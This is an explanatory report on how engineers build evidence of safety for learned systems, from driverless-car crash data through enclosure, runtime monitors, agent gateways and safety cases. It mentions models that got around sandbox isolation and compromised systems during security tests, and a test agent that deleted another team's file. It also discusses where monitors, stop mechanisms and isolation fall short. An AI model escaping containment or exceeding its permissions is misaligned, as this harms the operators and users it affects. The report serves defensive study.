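Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, runs driverless taxis in several American cities. By the end of September 2025, the taxis had covered 127 million miles. Waymo reported about 90% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries, and about 80% fewer with any injury, than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same places.

*Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) covers the first 56.7 million of those miles, to January 2025. Its data on Waymo's crashes come from the reports that companies must file with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, and its human benchmark is based on official crash records for the same areas, road types and kinds of vehicle. It counts crashes regardless of who was at fault.

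The largest improvement was at intersections. Vehicle-to-vehicle crashes causing any injury were 96% less common there than among human drivers (95% confidence interval 87% to 99%), and those in which an airbag inflated were 91% less common (76% to 98%). Injury crashes involving pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists were also less common, by statistically significant amounts. None of the 11 types of crash was significantly more common.

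An insurance study supports these results with different data. Di Lillo, Gode and colleagues (2024), in *Do Autonomous Vehicles Outperform Latest-Generation Human-Driven Vehicles?*, counted liability claims over 25.3 million miles. Waymo had nine claims for property damage and two for injuries, while human drivers would be expected to have about 78 and 26. Chance alone would rarely reduce 26 injury claims to two. If the benchmark of 26 is right, the 95% interval for the reduction runs from about 72% to 99%.

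#### Objections to the comparison

Waymo employees wrote the crash analysis, and other Waymo employees worked on the insurance study with the reinsurer Swiss Re. The crash reports and the method are public, so outsiders can repeat most of the calculation, but the mileage figures come from Waymo.

The human benchmark requires some judgment because many people never report minor crashes to the police, while Waymo has to report its own. Researchers therefore raise the human number of injury crashes, usually based on an estimate that 32% go unreported. Without that adjustment, an 80% reduction would be about 70%. The uncertainty affects the exact figure but can't explain the whole difference between Waymo and human drivers.

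The benchmark also includes drunk drivers, tired drivers and old cars. Someone deciding whether to replace an average driver needs that comparison, but it doesn't show that Waymo is safer than a sober, careful driver in a new car. The insurance study partly addresses this by also comparing Waymo with recent vehicles that have modern safety features. Waymo still had 86% fewer property claims and 90% fewer injury claims.

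Deaths are the outcome with the least evidence. At the rate that Kalra and Paddock used, human drivers would average about 1.4 fatal accidents in 127 million miles, and an equally dangerous fleet would have a 25% chance of having none. Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University who studies driverless-car safety, has repeatedly warned against drawing conclusions about deaths from too few miles. Fewer serious injuries probably mean fewer deaths, but fatal crashes often involve high speeds. Waymo opened freeway rides to the public only in November 2025, so its earlier record provides little evidence about high-speed crashes.

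An average can also hide a consistent fault in an uncommon situation. In late 2025, the school district of Austin, Texas, reported that Waymo's cars had illegally passed stopped school buses 19 times, including several times after a software update meant to correct the problem. Waymo then issued a recall to change the software again. Nobody was hurt, so the crash statistics were unaffected, but a child could have been crossing the road. Adding up miles from several years is also a problem because Waymo changes its software regularly, and by Littlewood's cautious rule each version should start its record from zero.

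### Why driving produced this evidence

Driving is a narrow task. A car has to take passengers from one place to another without hitting anything, and Waymo could narrow the task further by choosing the cities, roads and weather its cars drove in. This kept the operational profile fairly close to the conditions Waymo had already tested. When Waymo added freeways, it knew when the profile changed and could keep a separate record of freeway driving.

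Police forces and insurers had counted human drivers' crashes for decades before driverless cars existed, so researchers could compare the cars with human drivers without first agreeing on an acceptable number of injuries. Waymo also exposed the public to its cars gradually. It used safety drivers at first, then removed them for limited groups of riders, then opened the service to all riders and expanded it to more cities. Each stage produced evidence for the next, at a scale where a serious fault would have harmed relatively few people.

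Finally, a crash is easy to recognize. It leaves damage, witnesses and sensor recordings, and the law requires the company to report it. The evidence also comes from ordinary trips, so there are no separate test conditions for the car to detect.

A general assistant has only some of these advantages. People can ask it about anything, although a company can limit its task to, say, billing disputes. METR's timings provide a human baseline for how long software tasks take, but there is no equivalent of crash statistics for how often an accountant or a friend gives harmful advice. Developers can try a new model on staff and selected customers first, but a full release may reach hundreds of millions of people within days, and another model often replaces it a few months later.

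The largest gap is in recording failures. An assistant that answers 100 million requests a day handles 3 billion in a month. By the 3/n rule, that would be enough to support a failure rate below one in a billion, if the company knew that none of the answers had caused serious harm. No driverless fleet could collect evidence that quickly. But a person who takes a wrong dose on an assistant's advice may never tell the company, or even realize that the advice caused the harm. Coding agents' failures are easier to record, because companies keep logs of what the agents do and a deleted file is fairly easy to notice. Developers could obtain useful failure rates for these agents now by checking a random sample of real tasks and publishing the number of tasks and failures.

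## Engineering practice: enclosing an unverified component and arguing for its safety

Engineers often have to use a part whose failure rate is unknown or too high. They can still build a safe system around it if they limit what the part can do and verify the limit. A fuse, for example, protects a building's wiring from any appliance that draws too much current, including appliances invented after the fuse was installed. For a learned system, the limit can be ordinary software with a precise specification, even if nobody can specify what the model it encloses should do.

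### The HACMS project

DARPA, the US military's research agency, tried this on real vehicles in its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS) program. *The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) describes the work on two aircraft: a small open-source quadcopter and Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter that can also carry two pilots. A red team of professional hackers attacked the aircraft at each stage. They had the source code and all the design documents but were not allowed to touch the hardware.

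1. **Original software.** The red team had six weeks and found serious vulnerabilities in every vehicle. They connected to the quadcopter in flight, told it to ignore its operator, crashed the operator's computer and took control.
2. **Rebuilt quadcopter.** Engineers replaced most of the quadcopter's software with about 80,000 lines of new code, much of it in a language that rules out memory errors. They proved that the quadcopter discards any message that is malformed or lacks valid credentials. The red team had another six weeks and could not get in.
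3. **An untrusted part.** Real vehicles contain software that nobody can afford to replace. To imitate this, the engineers ran seL4 on the computer that handled missions and communications, and divided that computer into two compartments. One held the verified code that talked to the ground station. The other held Linux and an unverified camera application. Boeing set up the helicopter in a similar way.
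4. **Attack from inside.** The engineers gave the red team full administrator control of the Linux compartment. After six weeks, the team had not got out of the compartment or disrupted either aircraft's flight. In one test they attacked from inside the quadcopter while it was in the air. They destroyed the camera application, and the quadcopter kept flying normally.
5. **A verified boundary.** Engineers added a geofence, a monitor that overrides the other software to keep the aircraft inside a permitted area. Neither malware loaded by a disloyal mechanic nor a camera module that arrived with malware could make the helicopter leave its zone.

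The helicopter's safety pilot noticed no difference in handling with the added security. The red team's six weeks without a break-in is consistent with seL4's integrity theorem, which holds regardless of what code a compartment runs. But that result doesn't establish a failure rate, and the red team had nothing like the AI models that now find and exploit faults. The program also assumed that the hardware worked correctly.

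Isolation kept the quadcopter flying after its camera application was destroyed, but only because it could fly without the camera. If the autopilot had steered by the camera application's reports, the red team could have sent it false ones through a permitted channel, and seL4 would have delivered them. Isolation protects the rest of a system from a bad component, including an AI, only to the extent that the rest can work without that component's output.

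Enclosure also reduces how much engineers have to prove. Fisher and colleagues' list of verified programs includes RockSalt, a checker of about 100 lines that decides whether an untrusted program could escape from its sandbox, and Quark, a web browser that took half a person-year. Quark's developers verified a small kernel that controls what the unverified page-displaying code may do. They didn't need a specification for displaying web pages, so they could do this even though a browser is Dodds's example of a program that nobody can specify.

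### Runtime assurance

Engineers can also let an unverified controller run a machine under runtime assurance. A monitor compares the machine's state with a safe region, and a simple, thoroughly checked backup controller takes over before the machine can leave that region. The HACMS geofence is one example.

Consider a hypothetical delivery drone that must not cross a fence. A neural network flies it at up to 20 meters per second. The backup controller can only brake, which slows the drone by 5 meters per second every second. The monitor has to take over early enough to allow for three things:

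- The drone's measured position may be wrong by up to 3 meters.
- Up to 0.3 seconds can pass between the moment the drone reaches the switching point and the moment it starts to brake. In that time the neural network may accelerate toward the fence by up to 5 meters per second every second, though never beyond the top speed.
- The drone then needs room to stop. From speed v, it needs v² ÷ 10 meters.

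| Speed toward the fence | Distance covered during the delay | Braking distance | Backup takes over at (rounded up) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 m/s | 1.7 m | 4.2 m | 9 m |
| 10 m/s | 3.2 m | 13.2 m | 20 m |
| 20 m/s | 6 m | 40 m | 49 m |

This calculation assumes that the neural network does the worst thing physically possible for 0.3 seconds, so it doesn't depend on how the network works. Developers can therefore retrain or replace the network without repeating the proof, which avoids one of the main difficulties with evidence about learned systems. The network must not be able to tamper with the monitor, and a kernel such as seL4 can ensure that.

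The method works only if engineers can define the unsafe region and the monitor can detect that the system is approaching it in time for the backup to act. A fence on a map meets these conditions because the drone always has a rough estimate of its position. Trees are harder to avoid. If the sensors can't detect a tree until it is 30 meters away, the backup can't stop the drone in time from 20 meters per second. Engineers would have to limit the speed to 15 meters per second, at which the distance traveled during the delay and braking, plus the measurement error, is exactly 30 meters.

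Avoiding people is harder still, because the monitor may need a second neural network to recognize them. The safety argument would then again depend on an unverified component, now inside the monitor. And if the drone's owner wants it to avoid frightening people, nobody can specify the region.

As in other proofs, a false assumption can invalidate the guarantee. If a tailwind reduces the braking to 4 meters per second every second, a drone braking from top speed could overshoot the fence by 10 meters. The backup also needs a safe action to take, which is harder to provide for an airplane because it can't stop and hover as a drone can.

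*Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Cofer, 2023) describes a Collins Aerospace demonstration of collision avoidance. A neural network proposed one route around another aircraft, and a conventional backup planner proposed a second. A monitor predicted where both aircraft would go and chose between the routes. The engineers also tested the system with a moving storm and with a deliberately defective neural network. The other aircraft broadcast its position by radio, which made it much easier to detect. Detecting an aircraft without a working transmitter would require a different kind of sensor.

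### Limiting an AI agent

A language-model agent acts through tools, such as a command line, a web browser or a payment system. Developers can put a gateway between the agent and its tools to check each request before a tool carries it out. The gateway can usually hold a request while checking it, whereas a drone keeps moving while its monitor runs. This makes it fairly easy to detect a forbidden action in time if it passes through the gateway, but defining which actions to forbid is difficult.

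Suppose a company lets an agent buy supplies and limits it to $500 a day. A badly designed payment gateway might compare each purchase with the amount already spent, but record the purchase only after payment. If the agent has spent $400 and sends two requests for $80 at once, both pass the check and the total reaches $560. A correct gateway reserves the money before it releases the payment. Engineers can prove that the reserved and spent amounts together never exceed $500, whatever the agent requests.

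That proof would be valuable, but the agent could still spend $182,500 a year on things nobody needs. The gateway can limit spending but can't determine whether a permitted purchase is wise. The agent in Gray Swan's tests that deleted another team's file had the same kind of freedom, because it needed permission to delete things in order to clear space. A rule against deleting files in use would have stopped it, but someone would have had to think of the rule beforehand. To block a harmful message, the gateway would need a way to evaluate what the message means, which in practice is another language model that may make the same mistakes as the first.

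Developers also can't assume that an ordinary sandbox will contain a model. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* acknowledges that models with reduced safeguards got around isolation controls during internal security tests and compromised systems at OpenAI and Hugging Face.

OpenAI has since described several new limits. 日本時事新聞's news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) says that the company now trains its most advanced models without an internet connection and automatically stops a job if a monitor detects that the model has reached the internet. OpenAI can also stop a research job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt, according to the report.

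Those 35 seconds are like the drone's braking distance, and whether they are short enough depends on how fast the harm happens. Copying a terabyte of model parameters over a one-gigabit-per-second connection takes more than two hours, so only about 0.4% would get out in 35 seconds. But an agent that issues ten commands a second could issue 350 in that time, and deleting a database may take only one. Any delay before someone gives the order adds to the total. A fast stop therefore protects well against slow harms, but preventing fast, irreversible ones requires a check before the action.

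### Verified infrastructure for AI

Engineers could verify several of the programs around a model, including the gateway. Society Speaks' *Verified Machine Learning Infrastructure* (2026) describes a RAND report of the same name on whether formal methods could meaningfully secure the infrastructure that AI runs on. The answer depends on the component, because some have much clearer specifications than others.

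| What needs protection | What a proof could establish | What the proof could not judge |
|---|---|---|
| The model's parameters, or weights | Only approved programs can read them, and they leave the machine only in encrypted form | Whether an employee with approved access is honest |
| Separation between customers | One customer's requests have no effect on what another receives | Whether the answer each customer receives is right |
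| An agent's permissions | The agent can't use a tool or file that its owner has not approved | Whether an approved action is wise |

Keeping customers' data separate is hard. A company usually processes many customers' requests together on one graphics processor, so their data sit side by side in its memory. Servers may also save partial results for text they have already processed, to answer faster if the same text comes again. If customers share those saved results, one customer could learn from a fast answer that someone else had recently sent the same text. seL4's confidentiality theorem doesn't cover timing, so a proof about this software would have to address timing separately.

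*From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) describes Keystone, a project to build such serving software with machine-checked guarantees. ARIA's Safeguarded AI program funds the work, which is being done by researchers at Imperial College London and EPFL in Switzerland. ARIA says in its call for proposals that "speed from AI does not require trust in AI", since a proof checker can reject an AI model's mistakes.

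RAND has also funded a test of whether AI can verify code that is already in use. According to Galois' *High Voltage*, the project will attempt to verify about 1,200 lines of the Linux kernel that carry out the handshake for WireGuard, which encrypts network connections. At seL4's effort per line, this would take almost three person-years. Fisher and colleagues advised against verifying existing programs because engineers have to work out from the code what it was meant to do. WireGuard's protocol is published, which removes some of that difficulty. Anthropic and Theorem avoided most of it in their work on existing libraries by proving only that the programs don't crash.

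A developer can make verification easier by leaving features out. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* proposes running AI models in facilities that contain only purpose-built parts, with formal methods used for the most critical parts. Engineers could build these facilities with existing technology. Because the facilities would have fixed software, few outside connections and restricted physical access, RAND recommends them for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. A company that updates its model every few weeks and serves the public could not easily work this way.

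It is uncertain how much partial verification helps. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, ranks formal verification ninth in importance and argues that securing only the parts people can define already removes many of the ways an AI agent could exploit a system. That is true, but an attacker needs only one route, so verifying half of the components doesn't halve the risk. A blog post, *beliefs about formal methods and ai safety*, argues that gaps remain even if one layer of defense is solid, because a proof connects code to its specification but not the specification to the world. The post favors hardening infrastructure and considers proofs about the learned component itself unworkable. The evidence so far supports that view for large language models, but the view is too pessimistic for small controllers, since verifiers can already prove or disprove useful properties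 of those.

### Machine learning in safety standards

Standards for critical software assume that people wrote the program for stated reasons. In aviation, developers of the most critical software must trace each piece of code to a requirement. Cofer explains that this is useless for a neural network because neither its individual parameters nor the lines of code that run it represent design choices that anyone could trace.

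A joint committee of two standards bodies, SAE and EUROCAE, has been writing a replacement process called AS6983. Cofer described the draft as it stood in May 2023:

1. Engineers define the conditions in which the system will work and show that the training and test data are complete and representative of them.
2. They check how the trained model handles inputs that fall between its training examples, small disturbances, and inputs near the edge of the permitted conditions.
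3. They turn the model into a program for the aircraft's computer and verify that program by ordinary methods.
4. They show that the finished program on its real hardware has kept the properties they established for the trained model.

Cofer suggested starting with two kinds of application. The first is those where a failure would have only minor consequences. Certifiers could treat the network as a black box and test whether it meets its requirements. The second is more critical functions, for which he would allow only networks with a few well-defined numerical inputs. Engineers could round those inputs to a fixed set of values and test every combination. Three sensors with 100 values each give only a million combinations. Many such networks replace a large table or a slow calculation, so engineers already know what the answers should be.

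Even a network of this kind can contain a serious mistake. Cofer and his colleagues used a verification tool called Marabou to check a Boeing collision-avoidance network. They confirmed that the network always turned away when two aircraft were dangerously close and flying in the same direction, but found that it did not turn away from an oncoming aircraft at the minimum distance. Vision systems are too large for such an analysis and lack precise requirements, so Cofer expected them to remain a problem wherever certifiers demand the highest assurance.

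Other industries have added guidance alongside their existing standards. The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 mentions artificial intelligence only as a way of correcting faults, and advises against it for integrity levels 2 to 4. A companion document from 2024, ISO/IEC TR 5469, sorts AI technology into three classes. Class I can meet the existing safety standards. Class II can't fully meet them, but other methods can make up the difference. For class III, nobody has identified adequate methods. The document also distinguishes how a system uses AI. An AI component that engineers have separated well enough to have no effect on safety needs the least attention, which amounts to official recognition of enclosure.

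For cars, ISO 26262 covers hazards caused by faults, and ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when nothing is broken, such as a camera mistaking a white truck for the sky. ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, extends both to AI and calls for a structured safety argument. Like the integrity levels, these documents mostly govern how engineers work and don't establish a failure rate.

The first research gap that the National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) identifies is a lack of tools for specifying what data a learned component needs and for collecting those data. Suppose engineers want a pedestrian detector to cover six kinds of weather, four kinds of lighting, ten kinds of road and 20 kinds of pedestrian. That makes 4,800 combinations, or 480,000 images at 100 per combination. Adding five kinds of clothing raises the number to 2.4 million. The engineers could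 collect them all and still have no pictures of a person pushing a bicycle, because no category on their list called for one. As with a specification, engineers cannot check a data requirement against a danger that nobody has considered.

### Safety cases

Proofs, tests, limits and operating records each support a different part of a safety claim. A safety case combines them into a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Suppose a company wants to claim that its coding agent will permanently destroy customer data in at most one task in 10,000. The table shows a short hypothetical argument, with an assessor's confidence in each step.

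| Step | Evidence | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| The agent can reach the data only through a gateway | A proof about the gateway and a check of the network settings | 99% |
| The gateway refuses any deletion unless a current backup exists | A proof and tests | 98% |
| Staff can restore the backups | Monthly drills | 97% |
| The agent has no other way to destroy data, such as slowly filling records with wrong values | Engineers' analysis of what could go wrong | 90% |

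The argument needs all four steps. If the doubts about them are independent, the assessor's confidence in the whole argument is 0.99 × 0.98 × 0.97 × 0.90, or about 85%. If they are not independent, it can be anywhere from 84% (100% minus the sum of the doubts) to 90% (the confidence in the weakest step). More proofs about the gateway therefore cannot raise the assessor's confidence in the whole argument above 90%.

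The remaining doubt can matter more than the claimed failure rate. Suppose the company claims that the agent destroys data in one task in 10,000. The assessor is 84% confident in the argument for that claim and thinks that, if it is wrong, the rate might be one in 100. The average of the two rates, weighted by confidence, is about one in 600. If the company lowered its claimed rate to zero but left the doubt unchanged, the average would fall only to one in 625.

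A second argument for the same claim would help, such as one based on a separate monitor that reverses suspicious changes. If the assessor has a 20% doubt about that argument, the probability that both arguments are wrong is 3.2%, provided the doubts are independent. If one mistake could undermine both, the probability could be as high as 16%, in which case the second argument would add nothing.

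#### Use by AI developers

In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documents before continuing any reinforcement learning run for a frontier model. The company's early guidelines cover technical safeguards, operating practices and investigations of incidents in which a model misbehaved. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" because each new level of capability brings complex behavior, which makes it hard to match the rigor of aviation or nuclear power.

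OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, sets out three stages. OpenAI contains models in sandboxes during research, tests their alignment and monitors them closely when staff begin to use them, and adds protection against misuse when it releases them to the public. A safety case would be most useful between these stages, when someone has to decide whether a model may move to the next one. Google DeepMind's safety framework calls for a safety case before it releases a model with certain dangerous capabilities.

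#### Can anyone justify the confidence?

The main objection is that the percentages are hard to justify. The company in the example can defend its 97% with records of restored backups, but the 90% is a judgment about what the engineers have failed to imagine, and there is no record of how often such judgments about AI agents are right. Sizewell B's licensing showed that even with a mature design and plenty of evidence, experts may be unwilling to support the claim the builders want.

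A safety case can also merely confirm what everyone already believes. In 2006, a British Nimrod patrol aircraft that had a safety case caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the people who prepared the safety case had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for some 30 years, and that they had missed the danger that destroyed it.

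AI companies face similar pressure. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) points out that claims about AI safety still rest on evaluations by the companies or by assessors they choose. It proposes an independent body to accredit and fund evaluators. Independent evaluators would be less tempted to stop looking too early, but they would still have no record from which to calculate the 90%.

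Writing the argument as four steps is still useful, even if everyone ignores the final percentage, because a critic can see exactly where to attack it. One realistic example of data loss through wrong values, for instance, would refute the fourth step. A general assurance that the agent is safe gives a critic no specific step to refute. A regulator, however, should not read "85% confident" as a measured rate.

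### Which techniques carry over

Much of ordinary software practice relies on methods that take less work than proof. One is static analysis, in which a tool examines code without running it. Fisher and colleagues describe Infer, which Facebook runs on every change its programmers make. It takes less than ten minutes for a typical change, and programmers have to deal with its warnings before they can add their code. To run that fast, it checks only for a few kinds of mistake, such as unreleased locks and misused pointers. AI companies can use such tools on the software around a model, but the tools can't find these mistakes in the model's parameters, which are a list of numbers with no locks or pointers.

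*A Structured Approach to Identifying and Characterizing AI Vulnerabilities* (Alhajjar, Romanosky and colleagues, 2026) identifies 31 classes of weakness in generative AI systems and finds that most differ fundamentally from traditional software flaws. Many arise from the training data or from the way training adjusts the parameters. A company that only applied its existing security checks to an AI product would therefore miss most of these classes.

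However, developers don't always use the methods that work. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) judges that established techniques, including red-teaming and monitoring, could probably have prevented some recent AI incidents. Incident reports can show developers which of these techniques they neglected. Acting on a report is the hard part for a learned system, because retraining a model to fix one behavior may change others.

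The table compares eight techniques. "The model" means the trained parameters and the behavior they produce.

| Technique | What it needs | The model | The software around it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code review | Code that a person can read, with a known purpose for each part | No, though people can review the training data and the training program | Yes |
| Fuzzing | Many automatic runs and a reliable way to recognize a failure | Partly. Automated searches find bad prompts, but often nobody can judge every answer reliably | Yes |
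| Static analysis | Rules that a tool can check without running the program | No, except for simple properties of networks that verifiers can handle | Yes |
| Redundancy | Versions that fail on different inputs | Partly, because models share many mistakes | Partly, because separately written programs share mistakes too |
| Proof | A precise specification and true assumptions | Only for narrow properties, mostly of small networks | Yes, for components that people can specify |
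| Isolation | A complete list of the ways out and a limit that holds | Yes, but it can't judge what the model does within the limit | Yes |
| Staged release | Early users whose tasks resemble later ones, and enough time to notice failures | Yes, unless the developer has published the parameters and can't withdraw them | Yes |
| Incident reporting | Failures that people recognize, and a count of total use | Partly. Reports reveal failures, but a repair may have side effects | Yes |
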